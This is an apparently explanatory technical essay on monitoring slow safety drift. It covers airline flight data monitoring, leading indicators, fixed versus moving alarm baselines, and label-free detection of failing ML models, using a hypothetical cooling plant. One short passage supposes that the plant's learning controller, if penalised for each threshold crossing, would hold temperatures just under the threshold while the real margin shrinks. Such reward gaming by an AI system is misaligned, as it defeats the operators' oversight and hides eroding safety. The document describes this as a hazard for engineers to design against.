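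Safety managers therefore count minor events that tend to come before accidents, and ask experts to review the trend. In the cooling plant's normal state, a daily reading passes the 27 °C limit about once in a billion days, but it passes 25.0 °C about eight times a year, which is often enough for an operator to follow changes in the rate.

### How airlines monitor routine flights

Airlines call this flight data monitoring. International rules have required it since 2005 for airline operations with aircraft over 27 tonnes, according to *Flight Data Monitoring* (2013), guidance from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority. In the United States, the FAA's *Supporting Statement A* describes the equivalent programme as voluntary.

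The data come from a quick access recorder, which often stores more than the crash-protected flight recorder does. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) mentions recorders that hold over 2,000 measured quantities. Mechanics remove the memory every 3 to 20 days, or the aircraft sends the data wirelessly after landing.

Software then searches each flight for events, which are departures from the aircraft's limits, the airline's procedures or good flying practice. Many events have graded thresholds. Where procedures require an aircraft to be ready for landing by 1,000 feet, the UK CAA suggests triggers at 1,000, 800 and 600 feet to separate common lapses from exceptional ones. In an FAA example, an airline counts every bank angle above 45° but may contact the crew or investigate further only above 60°.

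Next, analysts check that each event is real. An accelerometer can stick and read 1.3 g on a stationary aircraft instead of 1.0 g, which makes ordinary landings look hard. Filtering can hide real hard landings by removing the peaks that reveal them. An event can also be harmless, as when an aircraft appears to stray from its approach path because it is changing to a parallel runway.

Analysts turn the valid events into rates, such as hard landings per 1,000 landings, so that a busier month does not look more dangerous just because it had more flights. A team that includes experienced pilots reviews the rates by airport, aircraft type and season. The EOFDM's *Flight Data Monitoring Analysis Techniques and Principles* (2021), from a voluntary forum of European operators, warns against drawing conclusions from flight data alone, because the recorder leaves out much of the context, such as traffic,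 workload and distractions.

To learn why something happened, the airline may need to ask the crew. In American programmes, the person who can identify the crew is a gatekeeper, usually a member of the pilots' association, who contacts them confidentially. Under a rule described in the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the regulator will not use data from an approved programme to punish pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

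If the team finds an unacceptable risk, the airline takes corrective action. In a UK CAA example, a new procedure leads to descents almost fast enough to set off the ground proximity warning. The airline revises the procedure, then checks that descent rates have fallen and that nothing else at the airport has got worse. British rules make a named person responsible for each step. Under the UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, the safety manager passes the problem to the manager in charge of the process, who should act within a time that reflects the problem's severity.

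The final check needs many flights. If a change halves the rate of an event from 5 to 2.5 per 1,000 landings, the airline needs about 4,800 landings before the change and as many after it for the fall to reach two standard errors. Those landings would include about 24 events before the change and 12 after.

### Corrections made and a trend missed

The UK CAA describes an airline that reviewed its go-arounds (abandoned landings) and found a crew that had waited more than 30 seconds between moving the flaps and raising the landing gear. The airline added go-arounds to its next simulator checks, which showed crews how easily they could forget the gear if one pilot missed a callout. This correction is sensible, but the CAA gives no rates from before and after it.

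The same guidance describes a trial on five North Sea helicopters in which the operator found significant safety problems, acted on them and monitored the results. British offshore operators then adopted the method before any rule required it, which the UK CAA counts as a measure of success. Voluntary adoption suggests operators found the data useful, but it does not measure how much risk fell.

In the best-documented example, an airline missed a trend in its own landing data. After one of its Boeing 767s landed hard at Bristol in 2010, investigators found that the airline's past data showed an unusually high rate of hard landings on runway 09. The airline had analysed its landings by airport, and Bristol's overall rate looked normal. For example, if one runway direction takes a fifth of the traffic and has 12 hard landings per 1,000, while the other has 4 per 1,000, the airport's overall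 rate is 5.6. The airline also had not set a rate above which it would act. The UK CAA now recommends analysing landings by runway and setting such limits in advance.

Dividing the data more finely produces more false alarms. Among 200 runways with the same true rate, about five would by chance show a rate more than two standard errors above it. The investigators knew which runway to examine because the accident had already happened there.

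### Counting events or measuring every flight

An event count discards most of the data because it treats a landing just below the threshold the same as a perfect one. Many airlines therefore also record a few measurements from every flight, such as peak acceleration at touchdown. The UK CAA considers these measurements most useful for finding trends before event rates change significantly.

In its worked example, about 3,000 landings by first officers have an average peak of 1.75 g and a standard deviation of about 0.2 g. If the peaks are normally distributed, one landing in 2,000 exceeds about 2.4 g. If the average then rose by 0.02 g, an airline could detect the rise at three standard errors by averaging about 900 landings. If it counted only landings above 2.4 g, it would need about 100,000 landings to detect the same rise. It would expect 71 hard landings among them, compared with 50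 without the rise.

Averages can mislead when the mix of flights changes. Captains in the same example average 1.55 g. If first officers went from making 40% of the landings to 60%, the overall average would rise by 0.04 g, twice the drift above, even though nobody was landing harder.

Anomaly detection compares whole flights, so it can flag an unusual combination of speed, height and thrust even if each value is within its limit. Nobody has to define the event beforehand. But an unusual flight can be safe, just as the cart-and-pole system that Lin and colleagues studied often behaved unusually while far from failure. A fixed threshold finds only known problems, but a reviewer can see at once which rule the flight broke. Thresholds are therefore better for tracking known hazards, and anomaly detection is better for suggesting new ones to the experts.

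Whichever method an airline uses, its definitions of exceedances have to stay the same. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2010 Annual C-FOQA Statistical Summary Report*, which covers business aviation, reprocessed all its earlier data with the event limits in force in March 2011, because changed limits would have produced false trends. Changing a limit had a far more serious effect at the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry* (Leveson, 2013) recounts that when the plant turned off the refrigeration for a toxic chemical, it also raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm. Warmer storage therefore no longer counted as an exceedance.

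### General indicators and Leveson's alternative

A leading indicator is a measure meant to show rising risk before an accident occurs. The process industry has spent decades looking for indicators that any plant could use, and the search intensified after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. The American Petroleum Institute later published a standard with four tiers of indicators. The first two count larger and smaller releases of hazardous material. The third counts challenges to safety systems, including excursions beyond safe operating limits, and the fourth tracks routine discipline, such as overdue inspections. A company can use the first two tiers to compare its sites and the last two to get earlier and more frequent warnings.

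The choice of what to count matters because a site can have few slips and falls while its pressure vessels are in poor condition. An earlier investigation into accidents at BP's Grangemouth complex had suggested that companies could gain a false sense of safety by managing rates of personal injury.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015) that decades of work on general safety indicators have produced little progress, perhaps because good industry-wide indicators do not exist. Most of the standards start from a hazard analysis, but in her view they treat accidents as chains of component failures and leave out interactions between parts that all work as designed. Many also omit hazards that seem unlikely.

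The alternative borrows from assumption-based planning, which the RAND Corporation developed for the US Army. Every safety analysis rests on assumptions about equipment, people and surroundings, and a leading indicator is a sign that one of them has failed or is weakening. In the cooling plant, one assumption is that a standby pump takes over within five minutes of a pump trip. Leveson's method would provide four kinds of response:

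- A shaping action helps to keep the assumption true, such as a circuit that starts the standby pump automatically.
- A hedging action prepares for its failure, such as a plan to shut down less important servers.
- A signpost is a foreseen change that calls for a new analysis, such as the arrival of hotter servers.
- Assumption checking looks for changes that nobody planned, for example by timing every real changeover.

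A slower changeover would leave less margin after a trip, as in the earlier pump-trip example. The changeover record would show the lost margin before any trip brought the plant close to its limit, but the ordinary temperature record might not.

Leveson would monitor any assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's life, without estimating how likely it is to fail, because such estimates can be very wrong. Boeing's analysis of the 787's lithium-ion batteries assumed one failure in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000, a rate almost 400 times as high.

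Leveson wants a set of indicators that covers every critical assumption and contains nothing unnecessary, but concedes that complete coverage may require a very large set. Someone then has to choose what to check and how often, which can bring back judgements about likelihood. Leveson accepts that plausibility can be seen as a stand-in for likelihood, but argues that people make smaller errors when they only have to separate the possible from the impossible.

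The two sides differ less in practice than their dispute suggests. Airlines use many of the same events, but the UK CAA's *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* tells each operator to choose its core events by assessing its own most significant risks. General measures help operators compare sites, and an operator can add measures based on its own safety analysis.

### Do indicators predict accidents?

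In one case that Leveson cites, NASA was collecting 600 metrics a month in its space shuttle programme just before it lost the *Columbia* in 2003, but none of them helped to predict the loss. In another, an audit at Bhopal two years before the 1984 disaster had listed leaking valves, bad pressure gauges and inoperable safety devices. Those findings were specific and correct, but the company did not make sure that anyone fixed the faults. Leveson also cites a failure to act at the Davis-Besse nuclear reactor.

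Like the Bristol landing, these are single cases that people examined after they knew the outcome. They show that a warning can exist before an accident and that a large set of metrics can miss one, but not how often the same warnings appear at plants that never have an accident.

A proper test would follow many sites from the start, but even a good indicator would be hard to confirm because major accidents are rare, which is also why safety managers use indicators. Suppose that 100 plants have ten major accidents between them in ten years, and that an indicator flags 20 plants that really are three times as dangerous as the others. On average, about four of the ten accidents would happen at the flagged plants. If the indicator had flagged 20 plants at random, four or more of the accidents would still happen at those plants about one time in eight.

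This weakens Leveson's objection as well as the case for general indicators. One would expect no demonstrated success from indicators that do not work, but also from fairly good ones tested against too few accidents. The assumption-based method, which Leveson presents as a hypothesis, faces the same problem. Its practical advantage is that an engineer can check directly whether a particular assumption still holds, without waiting for an accident.

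### Indicators tied to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Denney and Pai connect safety cases to operational data. Each of their safety indicators consists of a metric, a threshold and an exposure, for example no more than two failures in ten taxi operations. They aim to detect practical drift, a gradual relaxing of protections to improve performance, much like the migration Rasmussen described.

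In their example, a neural network estimates an aircraft's position from camera images so that a controller can follow the runway's centreline. One protection disconnects the network when its estimates go wrong. It worked in 24 of 32 tests before deployment, so its estimated reliability is 24/32, or 75%. The airport then allows a larger deviation before disconnection, to save time on the runway. By the original definition, the protection fails in four of the next ten operations. Denney and Pai keep that definition in the metric even though the rule has changed. Adding the new results to the old gives

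(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 30/42, or about 71%

They also raise the estimated chance of obscured runway markings from 5.0% to 6.7%. With both changes, the estimated probability of leaving the runway rises from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000. The risk stays in the "low" category, so a manager who checked only the category would see no change. But the risk ratio, which is the current estimate divided by the approved one, is 1.49. If the airport also delays emergency braking, the ratio reaches about 15 and the risk exceeds the approved level, possibly without any accident. Denney and Pai propose fitting a line to successive risk ratios and treating a rising slope as a sign of drift.

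These illustrative numbers show how unreliable such indicators can be with little data. Most of the first increase comes from the new estimate for obscured markings rather than from the weaker protection. The threshold of two failures in ten would also cause many false alarms, because a protection that still had its original reliability of 75% would exceed it in 47% of ten-operation samples. A workable indicator needs either more operations or a threshold chosen for a known false-alarm rate, as on a control chart.

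### Graded events in the cooling plant

The cooling plant's operator could set three thresholds below the limit. On the warming ramp, the expected number of crossings would change as follows:

| Day | Average inlet temperature | Days per 100 above 25.0 °C | Above 25.5 °C | Above 26.0 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 °C | 2.3 | 0.13 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 24.5 °C | 16 | 2.3 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 25.0 °C | 50 | 16 | 2.3 |
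| 300 | 25.5 °C | 84 | 50 | 16 |

Each threshold is exceeded as often as the one below it was 100 days earlier. The thresholds are 0.5 °C apart, so the ramp's speed is 0.005 °C a day.

Suppose the operator raises an alarm after four crossings of 25.0 °C in a 30-day month. With independent readings and no drift, this would cause a false alarm about once in 18 years. On the ramp, the alarm has a 46% chance of coming within three months and an 88% chance within four, by which time the average has risen by 0.6 °C. Gan's EWMA chart, which uses the value of every reading, takes 53 days on average to raise an alarm but gives a false one about every 500 days. Counting crossings is slower but simple enough to explain to a manager in one sentence.

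With readings every five minutes, dozens could exceed the threshold on one warm afternoon. The operator should count each continuous period above the threshold as one event and divide the number of events by operating hours, so that shutdowns do not lower the rate.

Temperature events would not reveal fouling that the controller compensates for by opening its valve, so the operator also needs graded events for control effort. In the forty-month fouling example, the average valve opening passes 80% in month 25, 90% in month 33 and 95% in month 37, which gives 15, 7 and 3 months of warning before the reserve runs out.

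Other assumptions in the plant's safety case call for checks of their own:

| Assumption | Check during operation |
|---|---|
| The thermometer reads correctly | Difference from a second thermometer |
| The chillers have enough reserve | Monthly test at full output |
| The controller warms the plant by at most 0.01 °C a day | Comparison of stored versions |
| The servers tolerate 27 °C | Server faults at different inlet temperatures |

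### One plant is not a fleet

Airlines have far more comparable data than the operator of a single plant. Ten aircraft that each land four times a day produce the 4,800 landings from the earlier example in four months. A plant with one reading a day would need 13 years to collect as many readings. Taking readings more often does not solve the problem, because neighbouring readings are so alike. The UK CAA advises that a trend should usually last at least eight quarters, or eight of whatever periods the analyst chooses, before anyone relies on it. The cooling plant's average reaches the limit after 600 days, before eight quarters (about 730 days) have passed. Eight monthly periods would be short enough, although each would contain few events.

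Small airlines can pool their data with similar operators. Owners of cooling plants could try the same, but their controllers would have learned from different buildings and climates, so a difference between two plants might be harmless. The UK CAA describes a similar problem in airlines, where crews at small, separate bases develop local practices. An airline can correct these by returning to its written procedures, but a learning controller has no equivalent unless its engineers keep an earlier version or a fixed set of constraints for comparison.

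A gatekeeper also cannot question a controller about an event, as they could an airline crew, but engineers can replay the event through every stored version of the controller. Engineers should keep the event thresholds out of the controller's reward. If the reward penalizes each crossing of 25.0 °C, the controller may learn to hold the inlet at 24.9 °C. The exceedance rate would then fall to almost zero while the average margin shrank from 3.0 to 2.1 °C.

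## Should an alarm compare with a fixed past or a recent one?

Control charts, exceedance rates and comparisons of controller versions all compare the present with a record of normal operation. Engineers can use a fixed reference, such as the cooling plant's first 100 days, or a moving one, such as the last 30 days. Either will show a large sudden fault, but whether slow erosion triggers an alarm can depend on which one they use.

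Moving references are meant to reduce false alarms. In *Recursive PCA for adaptive process monitoring*, Li, Yue and colleagues point out that real processes often change slowly for normal reasons, which causes false alarms if the monitoring model is fixed. They propose continually updating the model from new data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues call such false alarms inevitable under a fixed model.

Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004) take the opposite view in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*. They compare a baseline window with a window of the latest readings, and they consider it "crucial" that only the second window slides, so that new readings are always compared with the original distribution.

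Much of the dispute is about what counts as a normal change. *An improved weighted recursive PCA algorithm for adaptive fault detection* (Portnoy, Melendez and colleagues, 2016) includes ageing among the natural, slow changes that a model should follow. In the cooling plant, ageing includes the fouling that uses up reserve capacity. A monitor that adapts to fouling will raise fewer alarms because it no longer reports the loss of that capacity.

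### Why a moving average hides a ramp

Suppose an alarm compares each reading with the average of the previous W readings. Those readings are on average (W + 1)/2 samples old, so on a ramp that rises by s per sample,

gap = s(W + 1)/2

The gap does not depend on how long the ramp has lasted. In the cooling plant, s is 0.01 standard deviations a day, so a 30-day average gives a gap of 0.155 standard deviations. This is about 0.08 °C, the same as the error in the 30-day forecast in the earlier example.

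| Day | Average inlet temperature | Rise above the original normal | Rise above the previous 30 days | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.5 °C | 0.5 °C | 0.08 °C | 2.5 °C |
| 300 | 25.5 °C | 1.5 °C | 0.08 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 600 | 27.0 °C | 3.0 °C | 0.08 °C | 0 |

If the operator knows the normal scatter and sets an alarm for any reading three standard deviations above the 30-day average, drift alone will trigger it only if it is faster than about 0.1 °C a day. Drift that fast would use up the whole margin in a month. At the plant's actual rate of drift, chance alarms become only a little more frequent, going from about one in 740 days to about one in 450.

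The shortest moving reference is the previous reading. Engineers who use it chart the differences between successive readings. A sudden fault then produces one large difference, but the differences between later faulty readings look normal, and the operator may dismiss the large one as a false alarm (Hajarian, Movahedi Sobhani and Sadjadi, 2020, *An improved approach for fault detection by simultaneous overcoming of high-dimensionality, autocorrelation*).

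Lengthening the window widens the gap only in proportion to the added length, and ADWIN, which chooses its own window, also ends up following a ramp. Ending the reference window well before the present works better. Hajarian and colleagues describe a method that judges each reading by a model several steps old, to catch errors that build up gradually and look normal at every moment. If the cooling plant's 30-day window ended 90 days earlier, the gap would grow from 0.155 to 1.055 standard deviations, or 0.53 °C. A control chart would detect that quickly, but the gap would still be 0.53 °C on day 600.

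### Four common alarms on the same ramp

Many alarms use an absolute threshold near the limit. According to *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024), ships traditionally protect their electric propulsion motors with a fixed temperature limit at which the motor shuts down. Slow drift will eventually reach a threshold that does not move, but the alarm will come late. With a threshold of 26.5 °C in the cooling plant, the chance of an alarm reaches 50% only around day 290, when the average margin has fallen to about 1.5 °C.

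An alarm on the percentage change since last week has the opposite problem, because it responds to recent change but ignores the level. The plant's weekly average temperature rises by 0.035 °C, or about 0.15%, each week. Even a limit of 1% a week would let the temperature climb from 24 to 27 °C in 12 weeks.

A rolling z-score divides the gap by the standard deviation of the same recent window. This adds a further weakness, because the ramp itself spreads out the readings in the window. For a ramp without noise, that spread is s√(W(W + 1)/12), so

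z = √(3(W + 1)/W)

The slope s cancels out, so with a 30-day window z is 1.76 for every ramp, however steep. A steep ramp may raise an alarm when it starts, while the window still holds normal days. Once the ramp fills the window, the drift alone cannot raise z to three.

An anomaly model retrained on recent data has a moving reference even if nobody specified one. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) calls this an implicit reference window, because the model stores its training data indirectly. If the operator retrains the model every month on the previous 30 days of data, the gap rises from 0.08 to 0.22 °C during the month and drops back at the next retraining.

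The last row of this table adds a fixed reference for comparison and assumes that the operator knows the original mean and scatter.

| Alarm | Signal on day 100 | Signal on day 500 | Level for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold | 24.5 °C | 26.5 °C | 26.5 °C |
| Weekly average compared with the week before | 0.035 °C | 0.035 °C | 0.8 °C |
| Rolling z-score over 30 days | 0.15 | 0.15 | 3 |
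| Model retrained monthly, in standard deviations | 0.16 to 0.45 | 0.16 to 0.45 | 3 |
| Latest 30-day average compared with the original normal, in standard errors | 4.7 | 27 | 3 |

Commercial monitoring products do use references this short. Dynatrace's *Auto-adaptive thresholds for anomaly detection* describes a threshold for computer systems that the software recalculates daily from the previous seven days of data. The threshold is the 99th percentile of the one-minute measurements plus a chosen multiple of the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data). By default, an alarm requires measurements above the threshold in three minutes out of any five. In the documentation's example, a disk's write times rise because its workload has grown, so a static threshold of 20 milliseconds, set from the first data, would raise many false alarms.

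That is a good reason to adapt when slower writing is harmless, but the same formula would be dangerous in the cooling plant. If one-minute readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C and the operator adds one interquartile range, the threshold lies about 1.84 °C above the past week's average. It starts at 25.84 °C, rises with the ramp, and passes the 27 °C limit around day 236. From then on, the plant could exceed its limit without exceeding its alarm threshold.

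New Relic's *Anomaly detection* describes a moving baseline learned from one to four weeks of data, with more weight on recent data, but advises static thresholds for hard capacity limits such as disk space. Together, these alarms protect an operator against sudden changes and against reaching the limit, but neither measures how far the plant has drifted before then.

### Recovering the drift from a moving reference

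A moving reference weakens the evidence of drift but does not eliminate it. The gap of 0.155 standard deviations has the same sign every day, so a sufficiently sensitive cumulative test can detect it. The CUSUM in the forecasting example did not detect it, but if the operator instead adds up the daily gaps from the start, with nothing subtracted, the ramp contributes 0.155n to the total after n days.

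The random part of this sum grows surprisingly little. Each reading enters once with a positive sign, and then the 30-day average subtracts a thirtieth of it on each of the next 30 days, until nothing is left. Only the most recent 30 readings and the 30 before the start still count, so the total is

(W + 1)/2 × (weighted average of the latest W readings − weighted average of the W readings before the start)

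With independent readings and no drift, this total has a standard deviation of about 4.6. On the ramp, its expected value reaches three times that after about 89 days, when the temperature has risen by 0.44 °C.

As the formula shows, the test works because adding up every gap turns the moving reference back into a fixed one, the 30 days before the sum began. Restarting the sum each month hides the drift again, because the sum then reaches only about one standard deviation. An operator who can keep such a total could instead keep the original reference, which is simpler and makes the chart easier to explain.

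### The Boiling Frog experiments

An experiment in *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) appears to contradict the theory that a fixed reference eventually reveals any ramp. Hong trained controllers for four simulated legged robots (HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Hopper). For each robot, Hong also trained a neural network to predict the next sensor readings from the current readings and action. A rise in the network's prediction error was meant to reveal a change.

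Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a drift to the robot's velocity readings that grew by a fixed amount ε, the drift intensity, at each step. The tests covered 16 intensities from 0.0001 to 0.5. Three kinds of detector compared the prediction error with its values in the first 300 steps. One smoothed the prediction error and calculated a z-score, another checked for a rise in its variance, and the third checked for values above a high percentile of its normal values. Hong ran 80 episodes for each combination of settings.

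For every kind of detector, the share of runs with an alarm rose from almost none to almost all within a narrow range of drift intensities. Hong calls the midpoint of this range the detection threshold and says that slower drift is absorbed into normal variation. The size of the prediction network made almost no difference. The table below lists thresholds for the z-score detector at various settings, and its last column shows each threshold multiplied by the 700 steps available.

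| Robot | Threshold intensity | Sensor error after 700 steps at that intensity |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.0003–0.004 | 0.21–2.8 |
| Walker2d | 0.0003–0.003 | 0.21–2.1 |
| Ant | 0.0001–0.001 | 0.07–0.7 |
| Hopper | 0.007–0.012 | 4.9–8.4, if it stayed upright |

Nothing in the experiment could adapt to slow change, although the title suggests a monitor that does. The reference was fixed, and Hong had trained both the controllers and the prediction networks beforehand. Drift below the threshold may have gone undetected only because the experiment was too short. If a detector responds once the sensor error reaches a certain size, running it for ten times as many steps would let it detect drift ten times slower. A test that accumulates evidence would gain even more. By the earlier formula for the fastest detection of a ramp, with one false alarm in 370 samples, 700 samples are enough to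 detect a slope of 0.0003 standard deviations per sample, and 7,000 are enough to detect one about 32 times shallower.

The theory also predicts a narrow transition for runs of fixed length. The evidence from a ramp grows with the square of its slope, so doubling the slope gives four times as much evidence in the same 700 steps. The threshold is therefore better read as the slowest drift these detectors could find in 700 steps than as a permanent boundary.

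Hinder and colleagues give a general argument that some change will always escape a test, because smaller differences take more data to detect and no fixed amount of data is enough for all of them. A ramp eventually becomes detectable against a fixed reference because its displacement keeps growing. Against a moving reference, the displacement stays at s(W + 1)/2, so waiting doesn't help a test that judges each gap separately. This kind of monitor has a true boiling-frog threshold, below which drift could continue forever without being noticed. Engineers introduce the same weakness when they compare each controller version only with the one before.

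Hong reports that no detector responded, at any intensity, to a sensor error that rose and fell in a sine wave. But this error was much smaller than the linear drift it was compared with. At intensity ε, the wave was ε sin(2π · 0.01t), so it never exceeded ε, while the linear error reached 700ε. At an intensity of 0.01, Hong found 202 times the normal power in the prediction error under linear drift and 0.8 times under the wave, but the largest sensor errors were 7 and 0.01, respectively. Even the strongest wave, at an intensity of 0.5, was only about as large at its peak as a linear drift of intensity 0.0007 would be at the end of its run.

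Drift size does not fully explain why the detectors miss waves, though. On Ant, the z-score detectors responded to linear drifts that ended at 0.7 or less, and at the most sensitive setting to one that ended at 0.07, but they missed a wave of 0.5. Hong attributes this to positive and negative deviations cancelling over each cycle. That is hard to accept as it stands, because the prediction error is squared and so never negative. Testing waves and ramps of equal average size would show how much of the failure is due to the drift's shape rather than its size.

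At an intensity of 0.05, Hopper fell on average 25 steps after the drift began, without any detector having raised an alarm, which Hong calls "collapse before awareness". More than 99% of Hopper's runs ended in a fall at nearly all intensities, but about half did so even with almost no drift, so many of the falls are weak evidence about the effect of drift. Early falls also leave the detectors with less data, which may be why Hopper has the highest threshold even though its prediction network was the most accurate.

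This failure came from fast drift, since the sensor error had reached 1.25 within those 25 steps. Hong estimates that the detectors needed about 50 steps of data, twice as long as Hopper survived. The cooling plant's ramp leaves far more time than a good chart needs to detect it. The Hopper result is a warning for systems that fail quickly, but it provides little evidence about slow erosion.

The experiment does support one complaint about fixed references, since a reference taken from 300 steps evidently did not describe everything that was normal for these robots. Hong reports that CUSUM raised false alarms in more than 95% of runs without drift, because the prediction errors were not stable even in those runs. On Walker2d, the z-score detectors raised false alarms in 12% to 44% of runs at the lowest intensity.

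### When to reset a fixed reference

Even supporters of fixed references sometimes have to replace them. If the owner of the cooling plant installs hotter servers and approves a rise of 0.3 °C, Gan's chart, with its limit 0.20 °C above normal, will stay in alarm permanently and be unable to signal any further change.

When the test by Kifer and colleagues detects a change, it automatically clears both windows and takes the next readings as the new baseline. This works for sudden changes, but during a gradual rise, each reset makes the rise so far part of the new baseline. If the cooling plant's operator reset the baseline after each alarm from Gan's chart, the chart would raise an alarm about every 53 days, each time for a rise of only about 0.26 °C. The plant would reach its limit after about eleven alarms.

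Other rules are designed to keep faults out of the reference. The method of Hajarian and colleagues adds a reading to its moving window only if the reading is within the current thresholds, and returns to its original fixed thresholds as soon as a reading falls outside them. That protects the window from a sudden fault, but on the cooling plant's ramp almost every reading is within the thresholds and enters the window. Portnoy and colleagues update the model when false alarms increase and the process is known to be healthy. That second condition is hard to confirm during slow erosion because nothing has failed yet, so true alarms look exactly like false ones.

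Adding new references is safer than replacing old ones. *Learning, fast and slow* (2025) describes a method that compares operating data with several stored benchmark datasets and adds a model for a new condition only when a control chart shows that the existing models no longer fit. The old benchmarks remain available, so an operator can still check how far the newest accepted condition is from the first.

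### A budget for total displacement

The cooling plant's operator can use both references at once. The 30-day average helps detect sudden changes, and it settles within a month of an approved change. The original, fixed reference shows the total displacement. If only the comparison with the fixed reference triggers an alarm, the cause is probably slow drift or an old change that nobody has dealt with. As with any combination of charts, each comparison needs a somewhat higher threshold than it would alone.

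The operator still needs a rule for resets. One possibility is a displacement budget, a maximum distance the plant may move from its original reference before someone repeats the safety analysis. Each reset then requires a record of the old and new values, the reason, the supporting evidence and the person who approved it. The operator should measure displacement from the original reference instead of adding up the resets, because drift since the last reset also counts toward the budget.

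The operator can set the budget according to the upsets the plant must survive. In the earlier example, a pump trip warms the air by 2.0 °C, so a trip that starts at 25.0 °C would just reach the limit. A budget of 0.5 °C limits the average to 24.5 °C and leaves another 0.5 °C for daily scatter. On the ramp, the operator could accept the first alarm from Gan's chart, after about 53 days, as harmless and reset the chart. By the second alarm, around day 106, the average would have moved a total of 0.53 °C, exceeding the budget. The operator could not then reset the chart without a new analysis, and 2.47 °C of margin would remain.

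Replacing a thermometer can make the readings jump even when the plant has not changed. The operator can run the old and new thermometers side by side for a few weeks and record the difference between them as a correction, which does not count against the budget. Without that overlap, the operator could mistakenly attribute a real rise in temperature to the new thermometer.

A temperature budget also covers only movement of the operating point, not of the limit. In the earlier case, fouling slowed the recovery from a pump trip and left only 0.2 °C for displacement and daily scatter together, so a budget of 0.5 °C would no longer be safe. The operator has to recalculate the budget whenever a capacity test shows that the limit has moved.

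## Can harmful drift be recognised before outcomes are known?

A displacement budget limits how far the cooling plant may move, but it cannot show whether a particular movement has done harm. Machine-learning engineers would normally check this with outcome labels, which record whether each decision turned out to be right. A spam filter gets some of its labels within hours, when users correct its mistakes. A controller's most important label is an incident, and a well-run plant may go years without one.

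A long record without incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the daily risk of an incident is p and the days are independent, the chance of n incident-free days in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n incident-free days rule out only daily risks above about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 600 such days, the daily risk could still be 0.5%, or one incident every 200 days on average. Ruling out a daily risk above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 incident-free days, or 82 years.

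Drift makes the record even weaker evidence, because 3/n limits only the average risk over the period. The same 600 quiet days are compatible with no risk for 540 days and a daily risk of 4.9% for the last 60. If a controller retrains every day, each version also runs for only one day, and one quiet day rules out only daily risks above 95%.

### Why inputs alone are not enough

*Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams*, by Alencar, Cassales and colleagues, says that real drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, cannot be observed without labels when the inputs stay the same. An alarm computed only from inputs is exactly as likely to go off after a harmful change of this kind as when nothing has changed, because the inputs have the same distribution in both cases. An alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate would therefore catch 5% of such changes,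 and more data would not raise that rate.

In the earlier example, servers begin to fail at 26 °C instead of 27 °C, but the temperatures, loads and valve positions stay the same. No analysis of these data could therefore reveal the lost degree of margin before servers start to fail.

"Inputs" here means everything the monitor records except the outcome, so an extra measurement can reveal a hidden change, as a second thermometer does when the first one drifts. Feedback also helps, because the plant's response to each command appears in the next readings. A forecast of the temperature five minutes ahead can be checked five minutes later, which is why fouling is observable. Changes stay hidden when they affect things that normal operation never measures or exercises, such as the true position of a limit or the condition of a standby pump.

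Inputs can change without causing harm. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that statistical tests on inputs are independent of a model's performance and can therefore be too sensitive. To recognise harmful drift without labels, a method needs an assumption that connects inputs to harm. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that such an assumption lets a method detect more than a change in the inputs.

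*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes that each class of case looks the same over time and only the proportions of the classes change. Suppose software flags 90% of weak pump starts and 5% of normal ones. If the flagged share rises from 6.7% to 13.5%, the share of weak starts must have risen from 2% to 10%. This can be calculated without inspecting any pumps, but the calculation fails if weak starts begin to look like normal ones.

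### Tests on inputs, confidence and disagreement

A two-sample test checks whether two batches of data come from the same distribution. One version trains a classifier to tell reference inputs from recent ones. If the classifier does better than guessing on inputs it was not trained on, the batches differ. Other versions compare averages of many features, taken either from the raw inputs or from the numbers a network uses internally to represent each input. An engineer who treats the result as a test for harm assumes that harmful changes alter the inputs and harmless ones do not. These tests may also do worse in service than in the laboratory. In a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating Data Distribution Based Concept Drift Detectors*, Kanniainen (2023) tested two input-based detectors and found both significantly worse on real data than on artificial data.

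Another approach estimates a model's accuracy from its average confidence. Many classifiers attach a probability to each answer, and if those probabilities are accurate, a thousand answers with an average confidence of 93% should contain about 70 errors. This works only if the probabilities stay accurate after drift. But the model calculates them from the inputs, so if only the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, the estimate stays at 93% however many answers are wrong.

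Disagreement tests rely on the fact that many different models can fit the same old data equally well. If such models give different answers for new inputs, the old data cannot be used to tell which answer is right. An earlier method, Detectron, trains new models to agree with the original on old data and to disagree with it as much as possible on recent inputs. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, which avoids this retraining. The last layer of its network produces a probability distribution over possible scores, from which the monitor can draw many alternative sets of predictions.

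To calibrate D3M, the engineer runs it on many batches of ordinary inputs. For each batch, the monitor draws sets of alternative predictions, calculates how often each set differs from the main predictions and records the highest disagreement rate. These rates give the normal range. In service, the monitor does the same calculation on recent inputs and raises an alarm if the result exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded rates.

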